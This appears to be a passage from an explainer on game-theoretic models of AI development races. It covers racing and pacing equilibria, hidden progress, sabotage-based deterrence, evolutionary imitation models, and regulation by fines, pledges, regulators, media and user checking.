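A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB) until a disaster happens. Each unit of its own capability raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by a smaller proportion β, so both firms gain if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. They care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

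They compare two pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed in every state. In the pacing profile, tied firms race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed g, or pause if they are moderately above it. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while a firm that is ahead chooses the best time to stop and wait, which may be never. So if one firm breaks away from a tie, its rival immediately starts racing.

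Since the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to a firm as the real one. It determines which profiles are Markov perfect equilibria:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the racing profile is an equilibrium, and no Markov perfect equilibrium keeps tied firms at the threshold for good.
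- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both profiles are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

One cutoff applies when both firms slow down, and the other when only one does. A firm that follows the threshold gives up 1 − g of capability per year compared with racing, which costs it (1 − g)α in profit. It recovers (1 − g)β if its rival also slows down, because it then faces a weaker competitor, but it recovers nothing if the rival keeps racing.

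### A case with constant hazard

Suppose a year of racing adds one unit of capability, each unit raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent (α = 0.2, β = 0.1), and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Let the discount rate be 15 percent a year. These numbers, which are only illustrative, put the cutoffs at 5 and 10 percent a year.

If two tied firms follow the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year without risk and are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times their starting annual profit. If they race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, but the firms face a constant hazard λ, so the profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) times their starting annual profit.

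| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 7% | 50% | 10 | 8.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 70% | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing |

At a 7 percent hazard, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. From a tie, a firm that slows down doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival now sets the frontier. If the rival never slows down, even a firm with a small lead would rather race. By following the threshold for a year, it would avoid a 7 percent hazard but lose half a unit of capability, which lowers all its later profits by about 10 percent. At a 12 percent hazard, the same year of restraint is worthwhile, so racing in every state is no longer an equilibrium.

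"Low" risk in this model can be very high by ordinary standards. At a hazard of just under 5 percent a year, firms can't sustain pacing even though ten years of racing would bring a 39 percent chance of disaster.

Firms that start to cooperate late may also find that a pause takes too long. In the 7 percent case, tied firms are willing to pause only if they are less than about 0.83 units above the threshold, a distance that safety takes 20 months to cover. If they are further above it, they race even under the pacing profile, because they would give up growth during the wait while still exposed to the hazard.

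Punishments that depend on the full history don't make permanent pacing easier to sustain when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Firms could agree to race permanently if any of them stops pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat works only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, the same condition that applied to Markov strategies. Cooperation also isn't always cautious, because firms that are patient enough can earn more than under pacing by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold.

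### Faster safety research

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder to sustain, but it may not remove the racing equilibrium. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs approach zero as g approaches 1. In the 7 percent case, racing stops being an equilibrium when the threshold moves faster than 0.65. This happens because the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as a firm passes the threshold, however slowly the firm then moves beyond it.

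Suppose instead that the annual hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.8 percentage points for each unit above the threshold, with the other numbers unchanged. If safety advances at speed 0.5, racing is worth 11.6 and pacing 10, so firms can't sustain pacing. At speed 0.95, pacing is worth 18.2 and racing 17.7, and both profiles are equilibria. Racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed below 1. At 0.95, ten years of racing raises the hazard to only 0.4 percent a year, because a racing firm moves away from the threshold slowly. A firm that slows down alone therefore avoids little danger and still loses profit to its rival.

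Fudenberg and Koh prove that this can happen whenever the hazard is proportional to distance. Funding safety research can thus create a good equilibrium that firms still don't choose. Their model may also make coordination look too easy, because both firms always know exactly where the threshold is. Real companies disagree about how safe their AI models are, and each has a commercial reason to believe the threshold is still some way off.

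### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies usually have unreleased models that are more capable than their public ones. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys the new capability, which is also when that capability starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore gain a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival responds, and the rival can't close that gap if both then race at full speed.

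The longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing depends heavily on the hazard. In the example with constant hazard, it is about one year at a hazard of 5.5 percent and 4.7 years at 7 percent. At 10 percent or more, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, and below 5 percent they can't sustain it at all. The lag plays the same role as the length of a round in RAND's 2025 model, where countries needed time to notice that a rival had accelerated.

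Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded evaluators", outside organisations such as the AI evaluation group METR that would track research inside a company. This would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it, because both firms racing is still a Nash equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. The model understates the danger of secrecy because, under its assumptions, internal models carry no risk until deployment.

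Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that openness can raise or lower risk, depending on how much luck matters. They add luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues with a logistic contest function like the one Roussel and colleagues use. A performance lead matters more when the function's decisiveness parameter, m, is higher. At m = 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time.

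As in the original model, states relax if they learn that they are far apart and cut corners if they learn that they are close. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' calculations, with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when the decisiveness parameter m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Lower decisiveness quickly reduces the reward for cutting corners in a close race, but it has less effect on weak states, which create much of the risk when information is private.

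This is consistent with the case for embedded evaluators. If states could change their safety level later, they could use the same information to detect a broken agreement and respond to it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race is their example of a close public race, in which the launch of Sputnik revealed Soviet progress and the United States sped up a delayed satellite programme. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and didn't provoke its rivals into a race. These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but there is only one example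 for each combination of information and gap, and each has other possible explanations.

They also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too. These races become more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because a state that takes precautions lowers its own chance of winning while both states share the benefit. This version probably suits AI better, since a company in second place can also train and test a dangerous model.

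### Deploy now or learn more

Waiting can be valuable because it gives a state time to understand a technology. Real options theory, which economists use to value the right to postpone an investment, normally predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme. Tan's *The Suicide Region* notes that the United States and China are instead accelerating AI investment. It models their behaviour as a preemption game, in which a player that waits may lose the prize to one that moves first.

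*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice with two states whose knowledge of a technology can rise from level 1 to level 3. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a less capable one that it understands better. Greater capability improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of disaster. A state at level 3 can deploy without risk. Victory is worth 0, defeat −e and disaster −1, where e is again the enmity between the states.

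Making the technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, e is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Each has a 25 percent chance per period of moving up a level. The less capable version has a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, while the risk of the most capable version varies:

| Disaster risk of the most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
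|---|---|---|
| Just below 17% | Both deploy it immediately | About 18% |
| Between 17% and 20% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys the safer version | About 9% |
| Above about 20% | Both wait | About 4% |

The last column applies the model's rules to these values. Reducing the risk of the most capable version from 18 to 16 percent would raise the overall risk from 9 to 17 percent, because both states would stop holding back. The risk per deployment would have to fall to about 9 percent before the race was as safe as it had been at 18 percent. Stafford and colleagues report only the safest equilibrium in each case, so the risk with real rivals could be higher.

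In Stafford and colleagues' model, closing the gap can raise or lower risk, depending on how hostile and capable the laggard is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a small gap is always more dangerous than a large one when everyone's capability is public. Stafford and colleagues find that a moderately hostile or very weak laggard waits, and risk rises if it catches up. A strongly hostile and fairly capable laggard gambles while it is behind, so risk falls when it draws level. They compare this laggard to a runner who is just far enough behind to need to cheat. Export controls that leave a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore create more danger than either a large lead or no lead.

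### Restraint by threat of sabotage

The worst thing a firm can do to its rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model is race, but a state could also attack a rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage its projects with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical strikes. Fear of sabotage would keep every state from trying, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

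Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as its rival:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down and not risk a world war.

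Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and each of the others about 60 percent if the earlier claims hold. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that this dynamic slows AI development. These are one researcher's judgments, and the second claim depends on the third, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

Unlike the threat to race, sabotage is dangerous for the state that carries it out. Suppose a state would lose L if a rival gained a monopoly on superintelligence, and W if there were a war. An attack that prevents the monopoly with probability p and starts a war with probability q is worthwhile only if pL is greater than qW. If the two losses are equal, the attack must be more likely to prevent the monopoly than to start a war.

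One objection is that a state may not notice a rival's project, or understand its importance, in time to stop it. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely but notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Predicting what a new technology will do is also harder than spying on its development. The reply is that progress towards superintelligence would probably take months or years, which leaves rivals time to notice. Supporters of MAIM could also keep security at AI companies below the highest level so that rivals can watch them. But weaker security also makes models easier to steal, and a rival that can steal the leader's model has less reason to attack.

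Another objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, while AI research speeds up gradually, so a leader can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that ambiguity can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still restrains it. Minor sabotage could also show where a state's limits are before a larger attack. This second reply is weaker if the sabotage is secret, since the target may not know who sent the warning.

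Research on older weapons suggests that the lack of a sharp line may not be an insurmountable problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets imperfect information about a rival's weapons programme. The programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. However, experts disagree widely about how long superintelligence would take to develop.

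The most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. China may expect fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil, and no two nuclear powers have fought a major direct war. Delaney replies that states already tolerate cyberattacks, and that an attacker would start with those, leaving time to negotiate. Delaney adds that the American public would rather avoid nuclear war than win an AI monopoly, and that China could offer to limit its own AI in return, but acknowledges that American hawks might see any concession as submission.

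*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is RAND's assessment of the proposal. A follow-up essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Delaney disagrees, arguing that AI computing is concentrated in a few places that are fairly easy to sabotage. If the follow-up essay is right, p is low for every attack that keeps q low, and the threat fails even if L is very large. Moving AI development into underground or widely distributed data centres would lower p further.

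### Sabotage and preventive attack as outcomes

Rivals may carry out sabotage as well as threaten it to deter each other from racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

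Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Repeated play doesn't sustain cooperation here, perhaps because a player that expects a breakthrough to end the game sees little future benefit in cooperating. Cooperation becomes more plausible once Root includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger shared danger makes restraint easier to sustain.

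Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM's supporters focus on the opposite case, in which the state that is behind attacks the one that is ahead. According to a passage that the newsletter Import AI quotes from the study, the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first.

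Those beliefs determine L and can lead to war even if they are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. If leaders accepted this, they would have less reason to attack. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps sees a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities as the main danger and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners.

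Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume describes three ways to avert a preventive attack: protecting AI facilities so that the attack would fail, threatening retaliation, or reassuring the rival so that it prefers peace. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection lowers p, but a rival that can no longer stop a project may feel less secure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour resilience over trying to win or slow the race. They would strengthen the American AI ecosystem and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whichever country leads.

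A leader can also reward a rival for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, presents a dynamic model in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of technological dominance are high, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

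## Models where successful behaviour is copied

Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players look ahead, as a country does when it keeps a pact because breaking it would leave it worse off later. Each player uses a fixed strategy, compares its results with those of others and sometimes switches to a strategy that has earned more. Biologists developed the theory to study animals, whose successful behaviours spread because the animals that use them have more offspring. In models of AI development, behaviours spread by imitation, as when a company sees a rival profit from a shorter testing period and shortens its own.

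### The replicator equation

Imagine a very large number of companies, of which a share x always play Safe and the rest always play Unsafe. They meet at random in pairs and run the example race. Each strategy then has an average payoff, its fitness, which depends on x because x determines how often a company meets each kind of rival. The replicator equation describes how x changes over time:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_S − f_U)

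Here f_S and f_U are the average payoffs of Safe and Unsafe companies. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, and it spreads faster when the difference is larger. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly every company already behaves alike, because either few companies can be copied or few are left to copy them. With more than two strategies, each one's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

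The average payoffs are the same as those used to find the mixed equilibrium, with x in place of q, so the thresholds match the equilibrium values of q. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, f_S − f_U is 32.2x − 21.8, so Safe play spreads only if x starts above 68 percent. At 90 percent risk, the threshold is about 3 percent. At 10 percent, Unsafe is dominant and takes over from any starting point.

| Maximum risk | Share Safe at the start | Average payoff of Safe | Average payoff of Unsafe | Final population |
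|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 40.2 | 41.1 | All Unsafe |
| 60% | 70% | 42.9 | 42.2 | All Safe |
| 90% | 2% | 6.5 | 6.9 | All Unsafe |
| 90% | 5% | 8.1 | 7.1 | All Safe |

The thresholds are the same as in fictitious play, but the starting point is the mix of strategies across the whole industry rather than each company's record of its rival. A regulator could therefore change which equilibrium the industry reaches by persuading a few more companies to start out Safe, without changing any payoffs.

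### Chance in small populations

The replicator equation leaves no room for luck, which matters a good deal in an industry of ten companies. In the finite-population version of the theory, one company at a time reconsiders its strategy. It picks another company at random as a model and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_model − f_own)))

The Fermi function, which comes from physics, gives the chance that one company copies another's strategy. The number β, the selection strength, measures how closely copying follows payoffs. If the other company earns 20 points more, the chance of copying it is 50 percent when β is 0, 55 percent when β is 0.01 and 88 percent when β is 0.1. Companies sometimes copy a strategy that earns less, so worse strategies can spread by chance.

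If companies only copy each other, the population eventually settles on a single strategy and stays there. Modellers therefore add mutation, a small probability μ that a company switches to a random strategy. The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy introduced by one company spreads to the whole population. If mutations are rare, each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population then moves between states in which every company uses the same strategy, and the fixation probabilities determine its stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state.

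For ten companies playing the two-strategy version of the example race, with β at 0.01, the formulas give:

| Maximum risk | Lone Safe company converts nine Unsafe ones | Lone Unsafe company converts nine Safe ones | Long-run share of time all Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| 90% | 15% | 3% | 85% |

If strategies made no difference to payoffs, each fixation probability would be 10 percent. The starting point no longer matters, because chance eventually moves the population from either state to the other. In a large population, the favoured strategy is the risk-dominant one, which earns more when the others are split evenly between the two strategies. In the example race, Safe becomes risk-dominant once the maximum risk passes 66 percent.

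These long-run results may take a very long time to appear, though. In an industry of a hundred companies and at 60 percent risk, a lone Safe newcomer would take over about once in 80,000 attempts. Over any period a government cares about, such an industry stays where it started, so the replicator equation is the better guide.

### A race for AI supremacy

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used the finite-population method to work out when a race needs regulation. Their model is the ancestor of the example race and has the same speeds and the same round benefits and costs:

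| Symbol | Meaning | Main values |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds a Safe company needs to finish | 100 or 1,000,000 |
| s | Speed of Unsafe development (Safe is 1) | 1.5 |
| b | Market benefit that the companies share each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of playing Safe for a round | 1 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| p_r | Probability that a company that always plays Unsafe loses everything | Varies |
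| p_fo | Probability that others discover Unsafe play in a round, which costs the company that round's benefit | Varies |
| β | Selection strength | 0.1 |
| Z | Population size | 100 |

The race ends when a company finishes, which takes an Unsafe company only W/s rounds. Companies follow one of three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, or conditionally Safe, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Han and colleagues compare payoffs per round, so a company benefits from finishing sooner.

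In a short race, where W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, so the market benefit of 4 hardly matters. Two Safe companies share the prize after W rounds. Two Unsafe companies share it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Two Safe companies therefore do better than two Unsafe ones if p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent when s is 1.5.

Safe play spreads only if the risk is much higher than that. Suppose half of a company's rivals are Safe and half Unsafe. A Safe company shares the prize in half of its races and gets nothing in the others, so it averages a quarter of the prize. An Unsafe company averages three quarters and collects it s times as fast, so it earns 3s times as much as a Safe company before accounting for the risk of a setback. Safe play is risk-dominant only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent.

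These two thresholds divide short races into three zones:

- Below 33 percent is the "innovation zone", where Unsafe play spreads and companies earn more from it.
- Between 33 and 78 percent is the "dilemma zone", where Unsafe play spreads although all companies would earn more if all were Safe.
- Above 78 percent is the "compliance zone", where Safe play spreads without help.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation improves welfare only in the dilemma zone. In the innovation zone it would slow development that benefits everyone in the model, and in the compliance zone it would change nothing. With more than two companies per race, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include one Unsafe company that beats the rest.

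The same two tests put the example race's dilemma zone between 13 and 66 percent maximum risk. The 60 percent version falls inside this zone even though it has a Safe equilibrium and so isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why a long race is different

When W is 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so companies compete for the market benefit instead. Without detection, two Safe companies get 1 per round and two Unsafe ones get 2(1 − p_r), so Safe play is better for both when p_r is above 50 percent. But conditionally Safe companies outcompete Unsafe ones once p_r passes 25 percent, so between 25 and 50 percent, Safe play spreads even though companies would earn more if they all played Unsafe.

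Detection can have a similar effect. If others discover Unsafe play half the time, even unconditional Safe play spreads at every level of risk, although companies would earn more from Unsafe play whenever p_r is below 33 percent. Han and colleagues therefore recommend that governments restrain Unsafe development in the dilemma zone for short races, but encourage risk-taking and monitor less in the one for long races.

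The advice for long races rests on a doubtful assumption in the payoff table. Against an Unsafe rival, a conditionally Safe company plays Unsafe in every round but the first, yet the table gives it no risk of a setback. If it bore the same risk as its rival, conditionally Safe play would spread only when that risk was above 50 percent, which is also the point where Safe play becomes better for both companies. The zone of excessive caution would then disappear in the case without detection.

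The example race has a similar loophole. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a company that starts Safe and copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind. It never wins, so it never faces the setback, and at 90 percent risk losing becomes more attractive than winning. A real developer that cuts corners and comes second can still suffer a setback.

"Welfare" in this model also means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues found that the zones for short races don't change when a setback hurts other companies in the race. But the model leaves out people outside the race, so "innovation zone" describes what is good for AI companies. Counting harm to the public would widen the dilemma zone for short races, because society would prefer Safe play at a lower level of risk while the companies' incentives stayed the same.

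A government would also need to know p_r and s fairly well. If Unsafe development were three times as fast as Safe development, the dilemma zone would run from 67 to 89 percent, and a risk of 50 percent would move from the dilemma zone to the innovation zone.

### Fines, rewards and pledges

Later papers from the same group add sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments to the model. The example race is enough to show how these tools differ.

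At 60 percent risk, a fine of 10 on every company that always plays Unsafe lowers the share of Safe companies needed at the start from 68 to 37 percent, and a fine of 22 removes the threshold. A reward of 22 for Safe companies would have the same effect on the replicator equation, which depends only on differences in payoffs. But the reward would cost much more, because the regulator would have to keep paying every company once all of them were Safe, when there would be nobody left to fine.

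A blanket fine can also leave the companies worse off. At 10 percent risk, a fine of 56 would make them all choose Safe, and each would earn 59 instead of 61.2.

A pledge can avoid this error. Suppose companies can sign a commitment to play Safe against other signatories, with a penalty large enough to stop them breaking it. Signatories play Unsafe against everyone else. At 60 percent risk, two signatories earn 59 each, while every other pairing earns 27.2 each. Signing never lowers a company's payoff and raises it as soon as another company signs, so the pledge spreads from any starting share. At 10 percent risk, signatories earn less than non-signatories, and the pledge dies out.

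Here the companies make the right choices without a regulator having to estimate the risk, although the choices are again right only when judged by the companies' own payoffs. The pledge also depends on each company knowing whether its rival has signed, and on somebody enforcing the penalty. The White House Accord has no penalties and doesn't restrict speed, so it would not work this way.

### Unequal connections

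In the models described so far, every company is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues placed up to about a thousand players on networks, where each raced only against its neighbours. They used the payoffs of Han and colleagues' model but only the two unconditional strategies.

On a square grid, almost nothing changed when each player had four neighbours, and little changed with eight. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many connections and most players have few, Unsafe play fell markedly for almost all combinations of risk, speed and detection. It fell further when a player's neighbours also tended to be neighbours of one another.

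The likely reason is that many players can observe and copy a hub. When a hub plays Unsafe, its neighbours copy it and it then has to race against Unsafe rivals, whereas a Safe hub's rivals gradually become Safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential companies. However, the leading AI developers are a handful of companies that all compete with one another, which looks more like the fully connected case than a scale-free network. The result may fit the wider industry of suppliers and smaller developers better. The networks also suppress Unsafe play where companies would gain from it, so less Unsafe play is not always an improvement in this model.

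### Regulators, users and media

In Han and colleagues' model, Unsafe play has a fixed probability of being discovered, and nobody has to pay for the inspections. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) instead treats regulators as players who might also cut corners, as a private audit firm might. Users, developers and regulators form three populations. Players copy others in their own population, so each population has its own replicator equation.

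Let x be the share of users who trust and adopt AI, y the share of developers who comply with safety rules and z the share of regulators who enforce them. A developer pays c_P to comply and loses u if a regulator catches it selling unsafe AI. Complying pays when

u × x × z > c_P

A regulator pays c_R to enforce the rules, plus v to punish each offender. In the basic model it gets nothing in return, so enforcement always lowers its payoff and dies out. Developers then stop complying, however large the penalty u is. Users keep adopting AI if even unsafe AI benefits them, and otherwise they abandon it.

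Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first is a reward for regulators who catch offenders. In one of their calculations, the reward net of the cost of punishing is 1.5, u is 1.5, and both c_P and c_R are 0.5. If all users trust AI, regulators do better by enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by complying only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Once most developers comply, regulators catch too few offenders to make enforcement worthwhile, so they stop enforcing, unsafe development returns, and the cycle repeats.

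The second remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. Regulators receive funding b_R whenever users adopt AI, so a lax regulator now loses its income. Full trust, compliance and enforcement are stable together if enforcement brings in more (b_R) than it costs (c_R) and unsafe development costs more (u) than it saves (c_P). With b_R at 4, the remedy works when enforcement costs 0.5 and fails when it costs 5.

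The first of these conditions is harder to meet for advanced AI, because testing the largest models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power. When enforcement is too expensive, discerning users can even make things worse, because they refuse products that no regulator has properly checked, including some that would have benefited them.

Where users get their information is the subject of Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*. They add a fourth population of journalists and other commentators. A commentator can pay c_I to investigate, or guess and be wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation improves its reputation by b_I, and a wrong one costs it c_w. If all users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

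p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I

If commentators investigate developers, unsafe products lose their customers. Developers then comply as long as a sale is worth more than the cost of safety, even if regulators don't do their job. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. If commentators investigate regulators instead, all four groups can behave well together, but only if Alalawi and colleagues' two conditions also hold.

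This seems to favour investigating developers, since it requires less. The model assumes that a journalist who pays for an investigation always finds out whether an AI system is safe, which is unrealistic because even the developer may not know. When p_w is one half and c_w is 1, raising the cost of an investigation from 0.5 to 5 increases the reputational benefit needed from just above zero to more than 9. *Media and responsible AI governance* and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) also put language models in these roles.

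### When users do the checking

Users can also check products themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often and models users and developers interacting over ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, and some check every round and stop using a product that turns out to be unsafe. A fourth group checks until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks a quarter of the time. A fifth group checks less once it has seen three unsafe rounds in a row.

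If all users have stopped checking, safe development is stable only when the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the cost of safety. Users who check can make up for a weak penalty. In one calculation, a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. With a user who checks every round, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one loses that user after the first round and averages 0.39.

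Safe products make checking look like a waste of money. Under the replicator equation, developers become safe when the cost of checking is low. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycles as users relax, developers exploit them, and users become vigilant again. At a cost of 1, unsafe development takes over and users abandon AI.

Bashir and colleagues then replaced copying with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each player keeps a running estimate of what each strategy earns and usually picks the best. Players tried a random strategy 1 percent of the time. With the same payoffs, safe development now survived at a checking cost of 1 and collapsed at 2. When players experimented 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. When players instead gave four times as much weight to their latest result, safe development disappeared at 1.5. Experimenting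 helps because it keeps a few vigilant users in the population for when developers start to cheat.

### From copying others to learning alone

A company that learns only from its own results may seem to have little in common with a population of imitators. In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that, for one simple kind of reinforcement learning, the average movement is the same. The rule, which John Cross had proposed in 1973, works as follows:

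1. The player chooses at random, using a probability for each action, and receives a payoff r on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If the action it chose had probability p, that probability rises to p + r(1 − p).
3. The probability of every other action shrinks by the factor 1 − r.

Suppose two companies repeatedly run the 60 percent race, and each plays Always Safe with probability 70 percent. Dividing all payoffs by 1,000 puts them on the required scale. A company that plays Safe earns 0.0429 on average, which raises its probability of playing Safe by 1.287 percentage points. A company that plays Unsafe earns 0.0422, which lowers that probability by 2.955 points. Because each company plays Safe 70 percent of the time and Unsafe 30 percent, its probability of playing Safe rises by about 0.015 points per race on average.

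The replicator equation gives the same figure, since 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.0429 − 0.0422) is about 0.00015. In general, the average change in p is p(1 − p) times the difference in payoffs, so p behaves like the share x of Safe companies in a large population. The 68 percent threshold therefore applies to two companies that never copy anyone.

The match is close when each payoff changes the probabilities only slightly, and it holds for a limited time. A single player's path is noisy, so over a long period chance variation can push it past the threshold and leave the player stuck with the worse action. Players who keep experimenting behave more like a population with mutation, which is how Bashir and colleagues describe their Q-learners.

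### What copying leaves out

Neither imitators nor simple reinforcement learners look ahead. Suppose ten companies, six of them Safe, all race each other at 60 percent risk. An Unsafe company earns 41.5 on average. If it switched to Safe alone it would earn 41.1, so it has no reason to, and the population drifts towards Unsafe. If two Unsafe companies switched together, each would earn 47.1, and the remaining two would then want to follow. Two companies that looked ahead could easily work this out. The punishments in Fudenberg and Koh's model also require foresight, because a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to respond.

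Another problem is that AI developers have only a few rivals to learn from, whereas imitation works well when companies can observe many attempts and see which ones succeeded. They also can't observe all of their rivals' safety practices, and a company may succeed for reasons unrelated to its testing policy. Rare disasters are especially hard to learn about by imitation, because if a shortcut causes a disaster one time in a hundred, most companies that take it will look like good examples to follow. If a disaster ended the whole industry, no company would be left to learn from it.

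The replicator equation also can't introduce a new strategy, because a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. If the model includes only two strategies and the risk is 90 percent, an all-Safe population therefore looks secure, even though a company that played Unsafe in only the first round would beat every rival in it.

Mutation in these models only reintroduces strategies that the modeller has already listed, and those lists are narrow. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models mostly describe winner-takes-all arms races. Companies can also test one another's AI models, share safety benchmarks or agree in advance to distribute extraordinary profits, but a simulated population can't evolve towards these options if the modeller leaves them out.

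## Finding strategies by simulation and reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program that plays a race many thousands of times may find a profitable strategy that nobody had thought of, which modellers can add to their list. Researchers train some strategies, tabulate how well each does against the others, calculate an equilibrium from the table, train new strategies against that equilibrium, and repeat.

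### Why realistic races are too large to solve by hand

Over nine rounds of the example race, a rule that reacts to everything the rival has done needs 511 instructions, and the number of possible rules has 154 digits. With five companies instead of two, a company's four rivals can combine their moves in 16 ways each round, so a single rule for nine rounds needs about 4.6 billion instructions.

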